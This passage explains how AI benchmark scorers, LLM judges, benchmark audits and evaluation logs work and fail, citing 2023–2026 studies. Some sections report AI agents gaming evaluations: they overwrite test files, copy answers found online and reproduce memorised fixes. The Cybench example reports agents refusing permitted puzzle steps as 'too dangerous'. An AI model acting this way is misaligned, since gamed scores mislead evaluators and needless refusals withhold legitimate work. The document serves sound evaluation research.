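Researchers can study a scorer without running the model again. They can give the same saved outputs to several scorers and compare the marks, or have people check whether the marks are right.

### Five ways to mark one answer

Most harnesses use one of five kinds of scorer:

- **Option probabilities:** the scorer compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, and ignores anything the model writes.
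- **Exact match after extraction:** the scorer finds the answer in the text with a pattern and compares it with a reference, character by character.
- **Equivalence:** the scorer converts the extracted answer and the reference into numbers or algebraic expressions, and checks whether they are equal.
- **Unit tests:** the scorer runs a program the model wrote and checks what it does.
- **LLM judge:** a language model grades the answer against a rubric, a written list of what earns marks.

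In an invented example, the question is "What fraction of an hour is 45 minutes?" The reference answer is 3/4, which is option C in the multiple-choice version. The model outputs "0.75".

| Scorer | What it does with this item | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | Finds that B has a probability of 41% and C 38% | 0 |
| Exact match | Compares "0.75" with "3/4" | 0 |
| Equivalence | Converts both to numbers | 1 |
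| Unit test | Runs a function that returns 0.75 and checks that 60 times the result is 45 | 1 |
| LLM judge | Gives half a mark for the value and half for showing the working | 0.5 |

Exact match rejects a correct value because its notation differs from the reference answer's. Scoring by option probabilities gives zero because a model that can work out 0.75 in writing may still assign a higher probability to the wrong letter when it has to choose immediately. The judge's rubric also gives credit for working, which the other scorers ignore.

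Scorers have disagreed in similar ways on real answers. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict script rejected "f(x) = 2x" because the model had put the formula in a box. The equivalence checker Math-Verify accepted it, as did OpenAI's o3 acting as a judge. Math-Verify had trouble with answers made up of several separate ranges. o3 was the most permissive and gave credit for sets that were only partly correct.

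Rule-based checkers reject correct answers more often in some subjects than in others. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested a rule-based mathematics checker, using GPT-4o's marks as the standard. The checker accepted almost no wrong answers, but it rejected about 5% of the correct ones on one dataset and 14% on another. *General-Reasoner* (2025) used 50,000 answers from a wider range of subjects, all marked correct by Gemini 2.0 Flash. A rule-based checker accepted only 22% of them, and a language model trained for the job accepted 79%. Lists and free text were the hardest to check. The sample contained only answers that Gemini had accepted, so the test didn't measure how often the trained model accepts wrong answers.

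### The MMLU discrepancy of 2023

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation code. Meta had adapted the original MMLU code, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness. Hugging Face ran both of these and HELM's version on the same models.

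Each implementation defined a correct answer differently. For the photosynthesis question, the original code marked the model correct if "C" was more probable than "A", "B" and "D". HELM required the model to write "C". A model whose most likely next word was none of the four letters, such as "Zygote" in Hugging Face's example, failed under HELM but could still pass under the original code. The January 2023 version of lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. carbon dioxide".

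| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under the original code but trailed it by 3.9 points in lm-evaluation-harness. The prompts also differed slightly, so these results don't isolate the scorer. But the original code and HELM also used different prompts, and their scores were within 2.4 points of each other for all eight models tested. The large gap therefore most likely comes from comparing whole answers.

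That method lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of some weak ones, probably because the weak models could not handle lettered options. Biderman and colleagues found the same pattern on ARC-Challenge with no worked examples in the prompt. Falcon-7B scored 40% when the harness compared full answer texts and 26% with lettered options, while the stronger Mistral-7B scored 50% and 72%.

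Contributors to lm-evaluation-harness then rewrote its MMLU task to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the leaderboard's models. Other developers continued to report MMLU scores from non-standard prompts. In response, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) published results with one simple prompt format, along with every raw prompt and prediction. Hugging Face replaced MMLU with harder tests in 2024. It explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that the old benchmarks had become too easy and that some models showed signs of having trained on them. Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard as archived, after more than 11,000 models.

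### How wrong marks bias a score

A scorer can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Let θ be the true share of right answers, r the chance that the scorer rejects a right answer, and w the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The expected score is then

θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)w

and the bias, the expected score minus θ, is (1 − θ)w − θr. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this for LLM judges, but it applies to any scorer that marks answers as right or wrong. In their example, r is 10% and w is 30%:

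| True success rate | Only rejects right answers (r = 10%) | Only accepts wrong answers (w = 30%) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 65% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 93% | 84% |

False rejections lower strong models' scores the most, because those models give more right answers, and false acceptances raise weak models' scores the most. If a scorer rejects a fraction r of right answers and accepts a fraction w of wrong ones, it scores models too high when their true success rate is below w/(r + w) and too low when it is above. With r = 0.1 and w = 0.3, that threshold is 75%. The gap between two models also shrinks by a factor of 1 − r − w, so a real difference of 40 points appears as 24.

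The formula assumes that r and w are the same for every model. With unit tests they often aren't, because the faults belong to particular tasks. Overly strict tests, for example, can reward memorisation. If a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, an agent that solves the problem independently will usually fail, but one that memorised the original fix in training may pass.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

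OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500 that seemed sound. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

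The audit covered the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring one particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for features the description did not request. One task in the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others that the original developer fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% had other faults.

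*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, which is a lower bound on its error rate if OpenAI's reviewers were right. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. OpenAI's method was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong answers, since o3 would seldom fail tasks with such tests.

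GPT-5.2 still solved 31 of these tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly request, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the name from Django's release notes. OpenAI also got every leading model it tested to reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

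Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one, Codex-based agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task, and this review found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

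Nobody examined the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. But the engineers knew the tasks were suspect and could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have made them more willing to call a task broken.

OpenAI counts a task as broken if its tests are too strict or check too little, or if its description is misleading or leaves out requirements. Some of these faults make correct solutions fail and others let wrong ones pass, so the 30% figure can't be used to correct a model's score. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The best models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these passes, since the engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Agents may also have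 remembered the hidden requirements or, as in Cursor's experiment, found the fix online.

An independent audit had reached a similar verdict months earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, reported Claude's analysis of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was overly lenient tests. In one task, users had to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another task's tests came from a version of the program in which the operator "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of", so a correct solution would fail. This audit may have found weak tests more prominent than OpenAI did because random selection gives them a fair chance of turning up.

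Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, reports 8% false positives and 25% false negatives for SWE-Bench Pro's tests. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* says about a third of the verdicts Datacurve reviewed were wrong, so the two figures are apparently shares of all trials. If so, the tests understated the true success rate by about 17 points. But Datacurve used an LLM judge as its standard and has a commercial interest in the result.

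### Tests that accept wrong programs

Researchers can find weak tests by writing stronger ones and running them on solutions that have already passed. Yu, Cao and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-ABS* (2026). They first added tests for parts of the code that the existing tests never reached. They then generated plausible but wrong fixes and wrote tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing solutions from the top 30 agents, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) notes that all 30 agents changed rank.

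Stronger tests can be too strict, particularly those derived from the original fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that 53 of the 500 tasks had problematic added tests, which Yu and colleagues revised or removed before arriving at the 20%. Some of the remaining rejections may be mistaken.

The two kinds of error may largely cancel in the total score. Suppose the leading agent had also written correct solutions for all 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, and the tests had rejected every one. Its true score would be about 62 + 16 = 78%, almost what the leaderboard showed. But the tests would have misgraded about a third of the tasks, and another agent's errors might not cancel.

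People can also review the solutions directly. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided the acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Not all of this gap comes from faulty tests, because the maintainers judged whether the code was ready to use, not just whether it fixed the bug, and turned down some working code for poor style.

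METR also looked for valid solutions that the tests had rejected, and found them for one issue out of 27. That is far lower than OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR's older models probably failed many tasks because their code was wrong. With only 27 issues, the 95% interval for METR's rate extends to 18%.

Automated auditing would make such checks take less effort, but language models are better at some parts of it than others. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes an auditing tool that was compared with human annotators on 110 tasks. The tool agreed with them on 87% of tasks about whether the description was clear, but on only 69% about whether the tests suited the task.

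### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns problems like these into a checklist. The checklist covers two conditions for a valid result, outcome validity and task validity, as well as reporting. A benchmark has outcome validity if a pass means the agent completed the task, and task validity if only an agent with the ability being tested can complete the task.

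The checks for outcome validity depend on the scorer. For string matching, the developer has to allow for equivalent wordings and make sure that an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer. People should review unit tests, and the developer should measure how much of the code the tests exercise. For an LLM judge, the developer needs evidence that it is accurate, self-consistent and in agreement with people.

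Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with outcome validity, seven with task validity, and all ten with reporting. They then measured the effect of several faults, and used the checklist to repair an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On impossible requests, leaving the database unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
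| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The scorer ignores irrelevant extra text, and its judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
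| CVE-Bench | A "SLEEP" command in the database log counts as an attack, even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed, so the scorer looks for page elements that no longer exist | 28 points too low |

On the τ-bench airline tasks, an agent that did nothing outscored an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. When a request is impossible, a capable agent should also leave the database unchanged, so the scorer is right to accept that result. But the result alone doesn't show whether the agent understood the airline's rules or never attempted the task.

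These results date from 2025, and developers may since have corrected some of the faults. The method of finding them is still useful because it takes little work. Besides checking that the reference solution passes, developers can run one agent that does nothing and another that lists every possible answer. If either scores well, the scorer or the task has a problem.

### Choosing and checking an LLM judge

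Evaluators mostly use LLM judges to score essays, advice and explanations, and the choice of judge can affect the marks considerably. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied the judge model, the prompt and the rating scale, and found that the choice of model mattered most overall. When judges classified answers as accurate or not, they were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the design rarely changed that. But leniency fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts, and changed by up to 56.1 points when a different model did the judging. Shifts this large can't apply to all the answers when accuracy is so high, so leniency presumably describes the direction of a judge's errors.

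A judge's overall score can stay steady across reruns even when its individual verdicts change. In Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, a judge compares responses in pairs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the standard judge with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of the prompts. Telling the judge to give only a verdict label, along with related changes to its instructions, altered far more outcomes than rerunning did. A developer checking, for instance, whether an update has damaged a particular behaviour can therefore rely more on an average over many prompts than on the judge's verdict on a single prompt.

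Averaging several verdicts on each answer helps make scores more reliable. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had two judge models mark solutions to research-level mathematics problems 64 times each and took the mean. With this averaging, the rankings from its own prompt and an alternative prompt had a correlation of about 0.96. Changing the judge model made more difference. OpenAI's open models used most of the 1–10 scale, whereas a large Qwen model scored most solutions near 10 and so could hardly separate good ones from excellent ones.

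Evaluators usually validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people on a sample of answers, which doesn't show whether its errors are lenient or harsh. A judge that disagrees with people on 10% of answers gives a score that is 10 points too high if all its errors are lenient, 10 points too low if they are all harsh, and about right if they balance. A table that counts lenient and harsh errors separately shows this difference. The evaluator should also validate the judge on different answers from those used to adjust its prompt, because otherwise the judge will look more accurate than it is. Arawjo found this separation to be rare.

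### Correcting a judged score with human marks

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is one method for correcting a judge's bias with a small human-marked sample. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes PPI as accepting judges' bias and correcting for it, whereas most earlier work tried to build better judges.

Suppose a judge marks 2,000 answers and passes 76% of them. People and the judge both mark another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same run:

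| | Judge: right | Judge: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People: right | 134 | 6 |
| People: wrong | 22 | 38 |

In this sample the judge passes 156 answers (78%) and people pass 140 (70%), so the judge is 8 points too generous. The PPI estimate is

θ̂ = p̂ − b = 76% − 8% = 68%

where p̂ is the judge's score on the 2,000 answers and b is its average excess over the human marks. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which leads to the standard error

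SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + s²/m )

Here n is 2,000, m is 200, and s² is the variance of the difference between the judge's mark and the human one. The two marks differ on 28 of the 200 answers, so s² = 0.14 − 0.08² = 0.134. The standard error is 2.8 points, nearly all of it from the human-marked sample. Using the judge to mark unlimited more answers would narrow the 95% interval only from ±5.4 to ±5.1 points.

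| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 answers | 76.0% | ±1.9 |
| People alone, 200 answers | 70.0% | ±6.4 |
| PPI | 68.0% | ±5.4 |
| PPI++ | 68.7% | ±5.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 66.6% | ±8.5 |

The judge's scores alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. PPI++ starts from the human result and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's scores on the two sets of answers: 70% + λ(76% − 78%). Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ here is about 0.66, which makes the estimate about as precise as one from 330 human-marked answers, so using the judge saves people from marking about 130 more.

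That saving is modest because the judge is mediocre. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its marks and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation in this example is 0.43. Arawjo's software also does not apply a correction when there are fewer than 15 human marks.

The Rogan–Gladen method, which comes from medical testing, reverses the formula for the expected score:

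θ̂ = (p̂ − w)/(1 − r − w)

The sample gives r = 6/140 = 4.3% and w = 22/60 = 36.7%, so the estimate is 66.6%. Chen and colleagues prove that in large random samples this method always has a larger variance than PPI. Here its interval is even wider than the one from the human marks alone. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real data from Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between model responses. None of the seven judges they tested there was good enough for the method to beat human marking alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval.

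Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works if the human-marked sample has a different share of right answers from the test. If the evaluator had deliberately collected 100 right and 100 wrong answers, with the same r and w, the judge would look 16 points too generous and PPI would give 60%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 66.6%. But it requires the judge to make each kind of error at the same rate in the sample as in the test. That may not hold if the sample comes from another model, since judges tend to favour some models' style.

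PPI or PPI++ seems the better choice for an evaluator who can draw the sample at random from the run itself. To compare two models, the evaluator should draw a sample from each model's run, because the judge's errors may favor one of them.

### What a scorer definition should contain

The name of a scorer, such as "exact match" or "LLM judge", leaves many decisions open, including how to count trials that produce no answer. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 items right and 18 wrong, refuses 7 and runs out of time on 5. Its score is 70% if refusals and timeouts count as wrong, 75% if the evaluator excludes only refusals, and 80% if the evaluator excludes both. In a safety test, refusing may be the correct response.

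The rule for combining trials can matter even more, and its effect can depend on the rule for comparing answers. In five trials on the 45-minute item, a model answers "3/4", "0.75", "2/3" and "2/3", and then times out. The mean mark is 0.4, or 0.5 if the timeout is excluded. Pass@5 is 1, because at least one trial succeeded. Majority voting marks only the most common answer. If the harness compares strings, "2/3" wins with two votes and scores 0. If it treats "3/4" and "0.75" as the same answer, there is a tie, and the mark depends on how the harness breaks ties.

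A complete definition for a mathematics benchmark might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Code | The exact revision of the scorer, and the versions of the libraries it uses |
| Extraction | Take the text after the last "Answer:"; if there is none, give 0 |
| Comparison | Fractions must be equal; decimals may differ by up to 0.001 |
| Refusals | Count as wrong, and report how many there were |
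| Timeouts | Stop after 10 minutes and count as wrong |
| Errors | Retry provider errors three times, then leave the trial unscored and report it |
| Partial credit | None; every part of the answer must be right |
| Trials | Four per item; report the mean, with pass@4 as a secondary result |
| Judge, if any | Dated model name, settings, full prompt and rubric, number of verdicts per answer, and results on a human-marked sample |

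For unit tests, the definition also needs the test files, the digest of the container image they run in, and a list of the tests that must pass. An agent that passes nine out of ten tests scores 0 on SWE-bench but might score 0.9 on a benchmark with partial credit.

Epoch AI partly defines the score for the DeepSWE results on its website. The score is pass@1 over all scored attempts, from four runs of the whole benchmark. The downloadable data also include pass@4 and an interval for the variation between runs. A full definition would also include which attempts go unscored.

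Any change to a scorer, like a change to a prompt template, needs a new version number, and the evaluator should rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones. Hugging Face recorded the revisions of HELM and lm-evaluation-harness that it compared in 2023, so anyone can still look up the scoring rule that gave LLaMA-65B 48.8%.

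## Logs, and field studies of how evaluations are run and reported

To check whether a particular answer was scored correctly, a reader needs more than the scoring rule. They also need the question, the answer and the settings, which only a log contains.

### What a log has to hold

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts. The execution is the loop of model responses, tool calls and results. The outputs include the final submission, what the scorer saw, its rubric and its decision. An outsider who wants to check a result therefore needs:

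- the exact model version, its provider, and the full configuration, including the commit (the saved revision) of the harness and task code;
- the complete text of every request, with any system message and tool descriptions;
- every response, tool call and tool result, in order;
- each mark, and for an LLM judge its prompt and full reply;
- every error and retry, and the reason each trial ended.

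The inputs are hard to collect because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider each contribute part of them. Tool results are inputs too, and they can matter in unexpected ways. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed the agent a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could have revealed that it was being tested. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers discovered this only later. A log of only prompts and final answers would not have included the error messages.

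### Inspect's logs and a shared format

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the six main parts of Inspect's log. "Eval" holds the task, dataset, model name, package versions and generation settings. "Plan" lists the solver's steps, "results" gives the overall scores, and "stats" holds the run's start time and summary counts. "Samples" contains the full record of each trial. "Reductions" holds the combined score for each item when there were several trials.

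The record of a trial can be more precise than the description of the run. An evaluator may request "gpt-4o-mini" and get a response labelled "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", which identifies the model version used.

HELM and lm-evaluation-harness write logs in other formats, and most papers publish only scores. Batzner and colleagues therefore designed a shared format, also called Every Eval Ever, and software that converts logs from all three harnesses. Each run gets a summary record with the source of the result, the model, the settings, the scores, whether the model's developer ran the evaluation, and whether a lower score is better. An optional second file has one line per sample, with the prompt, output, score and any tool calls.

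| What is available | What a reader can recompute |
|---|---|
| Summary record | The ordinary standard error, if every mark is 0 or 1 and the record gives the number of items |
| Marks for each item and trial | Paired gaps between models, pass^k, and clustered errors if the items have source labels |
| Outputs and reference answers as well | New marks under a corrected scorer |
| Full Inspect log | All of these, with the package versions, task settings and solver steps needed for a rerun |

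By May 2026 the shared collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. It keeps conflicting results side by side, including both MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B, but the summary records often lack the settings needed to explain such conflicts. More than 98% of the results don't include the platform that ran the model. A few very large sources dominate that figure, but even when all 31 source formats are weighted equally, only 27% of records include the platform and 23% the temperature. The evaluators may well have known these settings, but nobody can recover them from a published score.

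The name of a metric can be just as incomplete. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and equals exp(L/N), where L is the total loss and N is the length of the text. On the WikiText dataset, Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if N counts tokens and 8.79 if N counts words, with the same L. Someone who compared a token figure for the original model in one paper with a word figure for a compressed version in another could mistake the difference in units for a 60% increase in perplexity caused by compression.

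### Analysing logs in seven steps

People can read a few dozen transcripts, but a large evaluation produces thousands. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and METR, describe a procedure that combines reading with automated searches. Their example is an evaluation in which a model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of security puzzles.

1. **Define the purpose.** The researchers wanted to know whether the low score was valid. They first noted the conditions of the test: 40 puzzles, ten runs, up to 2.5 million tokens per trial, and no limit on the number of submissions.
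2. **Build a database.** They removed empty and incomplete runs and gave the remaining logs consistent labels.
3. **Read a sample.** A random sample gives a general picture. Deliberate choices find problems faster: passes and failures, long and short transcripts, trials that hit a limit, and successes with suspiciously few steps. In the low-scoring trials, agents had called important steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.
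4. **Refine the question.** "Why did the agent fail?" became a question about refusals, with signs that a reader could recognise in a transcript.
5. **Build a scanner.** A scanner is any automated method for finding a pattern in logs. The first one searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed refusals in other words. The researchers then had a language model sort each transcript into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.
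6. **Check the scanner against human labels.** The sample for this check should include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, since otherwise nobody will find the cases it missed.
7. **Use the results.** An evaluator can rerun the refused trials, repair a task, or test statistically whether refusals predict failure.

The usual measures for the sixth step are precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that the scanner flags. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R). The refusal scanner had an F1 of 0.998 for detecting whether a refusal occurred, and chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time. Refusals are relatively easy to recognise, so these figures are little evidence of how well scanners detect subtler behaviour. After the check, the researchers widened one category to include agents that gave up and called the puzzle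 unsolvable, then tested the new version on the same labels, which is a weaker test than using fresh ones. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model the figures describe.

Some language-model scanners start solving the task in a transcript instead of classifying the transcript, and some report content that isn't there. Dubois and colleagues recommend marking where the transcript begins and ends, and requiring the scanner to cite the messages that support its classification. Changing the scanner model requires a new check against human labels.

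How accurate a scanner needs to be depends on the claim it supports. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a search for agents that delete a database. Such cases are rare, so people can easily check every alarm, and the scanner should above all avoid missing any. An estimate of how much some behaviour affects success needs a scanner with both few misses and few false alarms.

They also recommend counting the behaviour separately in passes and failures. If agents took a forbidden shortcut only in trials that failed anyway, the shortcut did not inflate the score. If 60% of trials with the shortcut succeeded, compared with 40% of trials without it, the risk ratio is 1.5. That ratio doesn't prove that the shortcut helped, because agents may have found it mostly on easy tasks.

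### Conclusions that changed

Kirgis and colleagues applied their method to the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, using results from 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, particularly those that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the benchmark or the agent was at fault, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found 25 faulty tasks: nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or scoring errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

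Removing 25 tasks that scored zero would produce almost exactly that increase. A pass^5 of 20.8% on 50 tasks corresponds to 10.4 tasks, and 40% on the remaining 25 corresponds to 10, so the removed tasks had contributed only about 0.4. Removing hard but fair tasks with the same scores would have raised the average just as much, so the correction is valid only if the 25 tasks were really faulty.

Reviewers didn't fully agree on which tasks were faulty. Kirgis and colleagues listed 25 of the 50 tasks, and researchers at Amazon had independently listed 24. Twenty tasks were on both lists, so the lists disagree about nine. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues listed, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. The models were therefore good at producing a shortlist but called too many sound tasks faulty. Their high recall may be overstated, because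 Kirgis and colleagues started from the models' flags.

The same logs showed a difference between agents that was not visible in their scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when simulated customers pushed for an exception to the rules, which would probably matter to an airline.

Kirgis and colleagues collected further cases from other evaluators:

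- METR found a scoring bug in HCAST, its set of software tasks, that had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.
- CORE-Bench had accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.
- The research organisation Transluce raised performance on a security test by 10% by installing missing Python packages.
- Web-browsing agents found a benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers, which made their scores too high.

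Cursor's audit found the copied bug fixes in the same way. These examples show that reading logs can overturn a result, but we can't tell from them how often it does, because people seldom write up a review that confirms the original score.

One objection is that a strong model may have to read million-token transcripts several times while the evaluator improves the rubric, which costs money that could pay for more trials. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a scanner reads each transcript only a few times, whereas an agent has to process its history at every step. More trials also wouldn't have corrected the HCAST scores. It seems better to read a small sample of transcripts before paying for more trials.

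### What users of 57 harnesses complain about

Zhao and colleagues studied the problems that harness users report in public. They collected 19,638 issues (bug reports, requests and questions on the code-sharing site GitHub) from the 57 harnesses up to January 2026. Two researchers separately labelled a random 377 of them by stage of work and underlying cause. Cohen's kappa measures such agreement as

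κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.89 for whether and where an issue affected the evaluation workflow and 0.76 for causes, which are harder to judge.

The researchers resolved their disagreements through discussion, then adjusted a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 until it closely matched their agreed labels, with a kappa of 0.93 for the workflow and 0.87 for causes. The classifier labelled the remaining issues, and 16,560 issues were about running evaluations. Because the researchers apparently tuned and checked the classifier on the same 377 issues, its accuracy on the rest is probably somewhat lower.

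Specification, one of the five stages of an evaluation, is where evaluators connect the model, the data and the scorer. It accounted for 41.4% of the issues. Nearly half of the issues with preparing a model involved remote interfaces, such as failed logins, changed addresses and request limits. About three quarters of the issues with preparing inputs involved loading stored datasets. The most common causes were missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on data (17.2%).

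Code that ran but calculated the wrong result caused only 8.3% of the issues. These errors are more dangerous than their number suggests, because nothing crashes. In one case, Hugging Face's Evaluate library was supposed to compute intersection over union, which measures how well a region that a model marks in an image matches the true region:

IoU = TP/(TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels the model marked correctly, FP the number it marked wrongly and FN the number it missed. The code left out FP. A model that found 80 of 100 correct pixels and wrongly marked 40 others should have scored 80/140, or 57%, but the code would have given it 80%. A bug in a social bias test in lm-evaluation-harness misclassified more than 8,000 answers because the code assumed a fixed list of ways to say "unknown". The same harness also gave Llama 2 7B 61.5% on the quiz TriviaQA with one piece of serving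 software and 7.0% with another.

Zhao and colleagues' figures are a good guide to where users lose time, but the 8.3% is not an error rate, because issue trackers can't show how common such errors are. Somebody has to notice a wrong score, decide that the harness caused it and write a report, whereas a failed installation is obvious at once. People who can't install a harness also never reach the scoring stage. The counts aren't weighted by severity, and popular harnesses attract more reports.

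The study also recorded which features the harnesses offer, and these data don't depend on complaints. Twelve of the 57 provide a ready-made container image, 13 can estimate the uncertainty of a score, and five can alert users when a score drops between runs.

### What benchmark papers report

Researchers rarely report uncertainty either. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The lack of support for these methods in harnesses may contribute, but neither study tested this, and researchers can calculate a basic standard error without special software.

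Benchmarks also seldom use the random samples that error bars for generalised accuracy assume. Only 7.0% of the papers relied entirely on random sampling, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets. For example, a benchmark that reuses questions from an exam that bans calculators will contain numbers suited to mental arithmetic, so its error bars won't cover performance on numbers that are harder to work with.

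To find the papers, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 conference articles for keywords, which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection. One main reviewer coded each paper. A second review of 46 papers gave an average kappa of 0.52 across the questions, which is moderate agreement. The 16% could therefore be off by several points, but not by enough to make statistical testing common.

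The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and everything after 2024. Papers also include only what researchers chose to report. Some may have calculated intervals and omitted them, and others may have tried several configurations and reported the best one.

### Rerunning published results

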